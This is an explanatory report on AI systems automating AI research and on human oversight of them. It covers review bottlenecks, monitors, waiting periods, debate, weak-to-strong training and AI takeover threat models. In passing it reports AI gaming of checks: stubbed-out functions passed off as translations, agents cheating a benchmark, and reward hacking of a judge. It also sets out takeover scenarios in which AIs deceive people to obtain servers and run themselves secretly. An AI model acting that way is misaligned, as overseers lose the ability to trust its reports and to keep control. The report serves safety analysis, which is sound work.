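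METR also has doubts about its measurements. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to forecast when AI will automate coding. According to METR, changing one assumption about how the time-horizon trend will bend can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

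Tadepalli's estimate of capability leaves out originality, so it could be too high or too low. If some research needs ideas that AI cannot produce, the work left for people will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests. Even if AI never learned to do the most original tenth of the work, though, research output could rise up to 366-fold at Tadepalli's central elasticity before that tenth stopped further growth. The limit would be tenfold if the tasks could not substitute for one another at all. On the other hand, an AI might have a few excellent ideas about training long before it could handle every long task, and his measure would miss that gain.

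### The fall in pretraining loss

Most of the data behind these models predate 2026, when one important measure began to change at a different pace. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its AI models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one half has a "perplexity" of 2, and the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki wants AI companies to use the figure as a shared measure for safety standards, and published it even though it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

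METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are measured using natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent. The change is more striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

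This looks like what a model of self-accelerating research would predict, but the loss does not show the cause. Loss falls when a company uses more computing power, better data or better training methods, whether people or AI systems devised those methods. Faster agents and more copies could have helped by testing human ideas sooner. The sample is also code from a single company, so a model trained on more code of that kind might predict the sample better without improving as much elsewhere.

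In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no help from AI. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could have applied all the human ideas it had accumulated, using computing power that was already available. The timing fits, and gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat".

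OpenAI's account of where its ideas came from also suggests that AI originality probably did not start the acceleration, though it may have contributed to the latest progress. Its researchers mentioned AI's help with pretraining ideas only for GPT-6.2 Astra, not for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the trend had broken.

A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean that AI became seven times better, or that its overall progress became seven times faster. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve alongside OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same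 loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

The loss has broken from its trend, but the broader capability indices have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens. A model may predict each token much better and still gain less from the long reasoning it uses to work on hard research problems.

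OpenAI could separate some of these causes by training a model with its 2025 methods on the hardware it used in late 2026. Any remaining gap in loss would come from better methods and data rather than computing power. To estimate AI's share of that gap, the company would need records of who proposed each change and who tested it. Even those records would not settle whether its researchers would soon have had the same ideas themselves.

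## Overseeing AI that works faster than people can review

Faster AI progress leaves people less time to check the work. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that human oversight would probably decline as AI does more of this research. Researchers already struggle to understand everything that AI systems produce, and automation would leave them with fewer readable results and less time to read them.

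A fast AI can finish an action before a reviewer can step in. When many copies of an AI are running, the problem is more often that they produce more than anyone can read. Both problems can occur even if reviewers could understand all of the AI's ideas.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets had to deal with programs too fast for people to intervene long before AI agents existed. On May 6, 2010, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when trading picked up, and it finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size,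 in which the firm entered some orders by hand and took the price into account, had taken more than five hours.

Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The selling program's rule called for more selling as trading volume rose. In about 15 seconds, the price fell 1.7 percent.

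The exchange's software then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, calls this feature "stop logic". When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Nobody could have investigated the cause in five seconds, but the pause helped because a program started it without waiting for a person, and because it gave buyers time to return.

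Meanwhile the disorder had spread to individual stocks, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. They could repair that part of the damage because a trade is a record that an exchange can reverse.

Regulators soon added automatic halts for single stocks. As *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains, rules from June 2010 paused trading in a stock whose price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. But a halt began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could set it off. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that prevents such trades. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading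 stops for five minutes.

AI agents are harder to halt in this way because their mistakes often give no clear signal. A program can easily detect a 10 percent price move, but an agent that sends confidential files to the wrong address may look just like one that is doing its job. Nobody can undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the files.

### The Bun rewrite

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes a project that produced more code than one person could have read in time. Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in the project going well, but he also lists what went wrong.

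The original program had 535,496 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. The new version was longer. Sumner's change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take the same reviewer 63 weeks. Reading them within the 11 days would have required 29 reviewers working eight hours every day.

The AI produced more than people could review mostly because many instances ran at once. At the busiest times, about 64 instances together produced about 1,300 lines a minute, as much as 195 people could read in that time. On average, each instance wrote about three times as fast as one person reads, so a few reviewers could have kept up with a single instance.

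Sumner first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating each common pattern, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Two other instances of Claude then reviewed every change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that would have released the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

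Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, with more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Its developers had written the tests in a third language, so they worked on both versions of the program. Sumner watched the process and read much of the new code alongside the original, but not all of it.

When Sumner saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At one stage, he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which met the request without translating the functions. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

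The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner's team has fixed them all, and the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one. One regression involved a line that runs in every version of the Zig program but that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost the same, and the fault did not appear in the version developers use for debugging. A tired reader could easily have missed it too, so we can't tell from the 19 regressions how many a full reading would have prevented.

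This case was well suited to skipping full review because the old program defined correct behavior and the tests could detect many departures from it. If the 64 instances had designed a new program, someone would first have had to decide what it should do in a million situations.

### More papers than moderators can handle

The website arXiv, where researchers post scientific papers before peer review, has a similar problem with quantity. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. If moderators spent five minutes on each, one month's papers would take about 3,400 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people.

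The site had already tightened its rules in October 2025, when its computer science section decided to post review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review (Singh, 2025). From October 2026, each submitter could post only two new papers a month. The site called this a stopgap in response to AI.

Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152. A per-person limit does not cap total submissions, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that number. The limit also treats a scientist with three important results the same as someone who used AI to write three thin papers. But it stops one person with many copies of a model from filling the queue, and moderators can enforce it without judging whether AI wrote anything.

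### Checking without reading everything

An operator can require a person to approve an AI's actions before they happen. This is the safest option for actions that nobody can undo, but waiting for approvals soon limits how fast the AI can work. Suppose an AI needs one hour for a job that would take a person 50, and has to wait half an hour for each of ten approvals. The job then takes six hours, which is only about eight times as fast as the person. This is Amdahl's law, with the reviewer as the slow part. A reviewer who gets hundreds of requests a day is also strongly tempted to approve them unread.

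Approvals work best for a short list of actions, such as moving money or deleting data. The list is hard to make because harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. A fixed delay takes less of a reviewer's attention than an approval because the action goes ahead unless someone objects, but it offers no protection if nobody checks the action during the delay.

Sampling takes even less work. A reviewer who checks 300 changes at random and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all changes are faulty. That is useful if small faults are tolerable, but it is poor protection when a single fault could be disastrous, because a reviewer who reads 1 percent of the output has only a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular line. In one 40-hour week, a reviewer could have read 1.6 percent of the new Bun code. Even if each of the 19 regressions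 was visible on a single line, the reviewer would have had about a 26 percent chance of reading at least one of those lines.

Automated tests can check everything an AI produces as fast as it produces it. After the rewrite, Sumner's team set up software that generates unusual inputs and runs them through parts of Bun. By July it had done this 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, few enough for people to review easily. But tests find only the kinds of failure their designers thought to look for, and an AI may pass a test without doing what the test's author wanted, as Claude did with the empty functions.

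An AI monitor can look for problems that no one wrote a test for, and it can read as fast as another AI writes. An operator can add monitors as the number of agents grows, but this uses up some of the gain from running extra copies. In a typical group of four instances on the Bun project, one wrote a change, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections.

Using many monitors also gives less protection than one might expect, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. Sumner's reviewers could not see the writer's reasoning, which helped keep one mistaken argument from convincing everyone, but they were still copies of Claude. Using a monitor from a different company might reduce this overlap but not eliminate it.

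False alarms make human review a bottleneck again. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If a person needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, the thousand false ones take about 167 hours a day, or the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the number of reviewers needed but let more real problems through.

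A monitor that only alerts people may also be too slow. In the ten minutes before someone responds, an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person can do more than eight hours' worth of human work. For dangerous actions, the monitor must be able to stop the agent immediately, much as the exchange's software stopped trading in 2010. Frequent false alarms would then seriously disrupt the agent's work.

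OpenAI has a system that monitors the AI agents working inside the company. In October 2026, METR reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had tested the system for three weeks and found gaps, including activity it did not cover. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### The price of going slower

Reviewers fall behind only when an AI produces work faster than they can check it, so an operator can always let them keep up by slowing the AI or running fewer copies. This requires neither a technical breakthrough nor trust in another AI. It fails only if the reviewers could not judge the work even with unlimited time.

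With one person reading every line, the Bun project would have taken about 63 weeks instead of 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers could have done the translation by hand in about a year, so full review by one reader would have eliminated the time saved. It would still have saved labor, since one person would have worked for a little over a year instead of three for about a year. The AI's work cost about $165,000 at list prices. At $100 an hour, 63 weeks of reading would have cost another $252,000.

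Many operators could accept that for software that controls a power station, but an AI company in a race may feel that it cannot. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if their own staff dislike the effects. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe similar pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

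Trading halts are easier to accept because they stop everyone at once, and no trader gains by ignoring them. CME Group still urged regulators to require uniform rules across all markets, since traders can otherwise move from a halted market to one that is still open. A company that slows its own AI research, by contrast, leaves its competitors free to continue.

### Anthropic's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two ways the company would slow down without waiting for its rivals. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the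 security of its weights. He considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the resulting ideas can still go into the next model.

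The 14-day wait acts on the feedback loop because it applies to each new model that might help build the next. Amodei also proposes that the law require all frontier companies to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland modeled both versions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

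| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The estimates all come from the same group's modeling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume the wait stays in force throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

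The total delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models has its own wait. It is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model during each one, and that model is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock calculate. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks development should stop.

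How much a wait helps oversight also depends on how people use it. In 14 days, a team can test how a new model behaves before it influences its successor. One reviewer working ordinary hours could also read about 32,000 lines of code, or 3 percent of the Bun rewrite. If the staff spend the time preparing for the wait to end, they slow the loop a little without learning much about the model.

Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States might keep its lead through a delay of 126 days, but not through one of several years. Lifland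 therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

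## Overseeing ideas that people cannot yet judge

A waiting period helps reviewers who could judge an AI's work if they had time to read it, but it helps much less if the work depends on an idea that is new to them. An engineer in 1800 with the circuit diagram of a radio could have studied it for a year without working out what the aerial was for, because nobody had thought of radio waves.

Reviewers of a new idea need to know whether it is correct, what it does, and what else someone could use it for. The third question can be harder to answer than the first two. Claude's 3SUM algorithm solves a textbook problem slightly faster, and Lean confirmed the main results. The algorithm's other implications are harder to see, such as the weaker case for trusting cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard.

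### What a proof assistant can settle

A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. For example, it could verify a future proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no mathematician could follow. A reviewer would not need to read the proof, but would need to understand what the theorem states and trust the kernel, the small program that does the checking.

But the kernel checks only proofs, not whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives the toy example of a library in which "IsPrime" covers only primes above 3. Lean would accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumed that "IsPrime" covered all primes would wrongly conclude that this holds for 2 and 3. In a large library, finding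 such an error can mean tracing a long chain of definitions.

AI reviewers can miss these slips. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, found three false statements that an AI had missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

A correct Lean proof can also come with a faulty explanation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that mathematicians might accept a wrong written argument because of a mistranslated Lean proof, and so misunderstand the whole problem. They usually rely on the "smell" of a proof, as Klowden and Tao (2026) call it in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. A good proof has a clear strategy and shows where the main difficulties are resolved. But AI systems learn to write text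 that looks like a good proof, so a convincing style is weaker evidence when an AI wrote the proof.

### A theorem and a training method

Many important ideas contain no claim that Lean could check. Anthropic (2026) reported an experiment in which Claude looked for new ways to train faults such as deception out of AI models. Claude's best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and preserved the model's other abilities. It also remained effective in an automated audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

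These are sensible tests, but they establish much less than a proof does. The theorem about 3SUM covers every possible list of numbers, while the audit covers only the conversations that took place. Lean has no formal definition of honesty to check against. A trained model might score better because it deceives less or because it has learned to recognize the test. The training might also have changed something nobody measured, such as how easily the model gives in to a persistent user, and a developer who adopts the method would build any such side effect into the model.

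*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. The paper is mainly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In most sciences, mistakes are tolerable because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the belief harmed nobody before experiments and relativity ended it. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, it may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

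Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors AI agents make in research to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some will be mistakes that few people would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that researchers are checking it for a hidden goal.

More evidence may not solve the problem. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20 percent chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is false in a way that misleads every experiment, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. A reviewer who doesn't understand the experiments well enough to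 notice the shared assumption will be far too confident.

### Breaking a task into parts

Researchers have proposed several ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger AI. One is to split a hard question into easier ones, have people or trusted AIs answer those, and combine the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which uses the combined answer as a training signal for a model on the hard question.

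Splitting a task into parts fails if the parts leave out what matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI divided tasks into parts, sent some to people and assembled the answers. Only one of 12 results was correct, and it was for an organic chemistry problem that already came in steps. Another task was to review the record of an agent that had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The AI produced 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence, so no person saw them.

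Twelve cases is a very small sample, and the instructions had directed the AI toward the content of each record instead of the question about it. Better instructions might fix the second problem. A new idea poses a more basic difficulty, because whoever divides up the question has to know which parts matter. The engineer of 1800 could ask about every wire and coil in the radio and never ask about waves. Bowkis and colleagues add that some parts will still require difficult judgments, and that no existing method is good at combining uncertain answers whose errors are related.

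### Debate between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that the AI with the right answer can expose flaws that the judge would miss alone. Developers can use the verdict directly or as a reward in training. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it, much as a chatbot's user does.

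In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. When several judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

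The gain is real, but guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The judges also struggled because they lacked facts, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. A short text can supply those facts, but supplying a missing concept is probably harder.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when to expect a gain. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticized it. Criticism helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong,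 and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain.

When the judge has to check the critic's claims, the method works only if the judge can do so. A critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input without understanding the rest of the program. But if a training method might make a model less honest in a year, the critic may have no such example to point to.

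Debate has also worked for training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge.

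This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers acknowledge that it also keeps the critic from explaining itself fully. Such a limit would seriously handicap a critic that had to teach the judge a new concept first.

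### Training under a weak supervisor

A developer can also train a strong model on answers from a weaker one and hope that it learns the task without copying the mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

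The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

AI agents have become good at improving this number. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. On tasks the agents had not used to develop it, their best method recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. It produced no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

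Some of the agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It warns that future methods could amount to an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical report on the experiment, already calls one method alien. That method keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit patterns inside the strong model. People could still read the code and see each step, so these ideas are strange but, for now, understandable.

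Supervision by a weaker model often fails when conditions change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. Supervision also works less well when the gap in ability is wide. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were closer in size. A mathematical analysis, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), concludes that the strong model improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

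Researchers can measure the recovered gap only because they know the right answers and hide them from the student. Nobody knows the right answers about ideas that people cannot yet judge, so a developer would have to trust that a method that worked on questions with known answers also works on those ideas.

### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight weakens as the AI becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had language models play games as either the overseer or an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated d points below its opponent in a game wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), which is 9 percent at a gap of 400 and 1 percent at 800. Skill at overseeing can rise faster or slower than general ability, so the same gap in general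 ability gives different results in different games.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but guessing between two sides would succeed about half the time. The figures also allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three independent checks each work 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time.

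The games are much simpler than real oversight, and they don't isolate originality. In the programming game, for example, stronger models did better mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, and the working flaws were no harder to detect. The results show that overseers do worse against more capable opponents, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar ideas.

In his June 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made a rough judgment about whether people could control AIs at larger capability gaps. He forecast that AIs a year after full automation would be about six standard deviations above the human range. He thinks people probably could not control them at the speed and scale he expects without trusted AI systems substantially better than the best ones then available. He thinks AIs only four standard deviations above the human range, with substantial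 limits on their speed and scale, "might just barely be controllable" with a great deal of human auditing. Those AIs would have to do much less work in total and pause at points to give people time to respond.

If developers instead went as fast as possible and made little effort at control, Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding egregious security failures at perhaps 10 to 20 percent, even with extensive security against human attackers. One such failure would be AIs secretly running themselves on a large share of the company's computers. Preventing that does not require people to understand every idea the AIs have, so control in his sense is easier than judging their research. His two cases differ in speed, scale and ability, and he does not estimate how much slowing down alone would help with the stronger AIs.

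### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Reviewers might close some of the gap by learning from the AI. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero had taught itself chess without human games, so it might have concepts that people lack.

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that separated its chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, partly because it required a weaker version that rarely chose AlphaZero's moves before seeing the examples. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining patterns because these did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well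 enough from human ones.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
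| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that looked minor but made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had missed this idea and solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying it, but solved two of four afterward.

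Four players are too few for firm conclusions, and the lesson may only have prompted them to look for stranger moves. The filters also selected concepts that another learner could pick up, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. But the teaching was very basic. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues suggest that the players might have gained a deeper understanding with unlimited study time or the chance to try moves against AlphaZero.

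Language models make such teaching easier to arrange. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model explain its concepts in conversation and quiz a person to find gaps in their understanding. Researchers could then test whether the person can predict how a concept applies to new cases. But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which trained people on electrical circuits and tested them on related problems, concluded that AI-written explanations are not yet enough to teach a general learning strategy.

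### Is enough time enough?

People can learn many ideas that they could never have invented. Students learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took many centuries to develop it. Two experts turned Claude's 3SUM algorithm into a readable paper within weeks. If people can learn most AI ideas this way, originality is only a temporary obstacle, and operators can handle it as they would handle speed, by slowing the AI until people catch up.

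This could be very slow. If specialists need a month to understand each new idea and an AI produces one a day, they will have learned 12 of the first year's 365. Keeping up would mean using the AI's ideas at a thirtieth of the rate at which it produces them, or training 30 times as many specialists. Some of the delay would come from length rather than originality. At 20 pages per working day, the 60,000-page version of the Riemann proof would take about 12 years to read, even if every step were routine.

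Students also learn calculus from teachers who have no reason to mislead them and from books that generations of readers have corrected. With a new AI idea, the only teacher may be the AI that proposed it. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable measure of learning in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person. But a reviewer needs to notice when the AI is wrong, and learning to think as the AI does may make its mistakes more convincing.

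Even a well-understood idea can have effects that nobody foresees. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and chemists knew the molecules well, but researchers did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. More study time would not necessarily have revealed this sooner, because someone first had to think to ask what happens to the gases high in the atmosphere.

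Originality is therefore the harder problem for oversight for ideas that are difficult to test safely, such as new ways of training powerful AI. This claim is much weaker for a theorem, or for a program whose effects people can observe and undo. An operator can refuse to use hard-to-test ideas that people don't yet understand, but this gives up some of the benefits of a more original AI. It is also possible only while the AI submits its ideas for approval. An AI that can act on its own might use an idea before any reviewer knows it exists.

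## Catastrophic harm by known methods and by new ones

An AI acting on its own might not need a new idea to cause a catastrophe. People already know how to build nuclear weapons, spread diseases and break into computer networks. A small group that wants to do these things usually lacks skilled people, money and time. An AI that works fast or in many copies could supply the skill and perhaps some of the money.

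### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI no smarter than people could still overpower humanity. His Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that AI systems have somehow come to coordinate against people and addresses only whether they would win.

Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task takes far more computing power to train than to run. On one set of estimates, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

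The AIs would also need computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests they might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or fake the records of a company that believed the AIs were still working for it. They could then use those computers to develop weapons and break into other systems. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

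One common objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that these checks would fail if the AIs sided with each other against people. Another objection is that people would see warning signs. He agrees that they probably would, but notes that revolutions have warning signs too, and that rebels often wait until they have a real chance of success.

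The numbers may not fit together as he describes. In Greenblatt's forecast, AI labor matches 200 million human workers only once each AI is as good as the best researcher that 16,000 Earths would produce. If that is roughly right, AI systems will be far better than people before there are hundreds of millions of them, so there may never be a huge number of AIs with only ordinary human ability.

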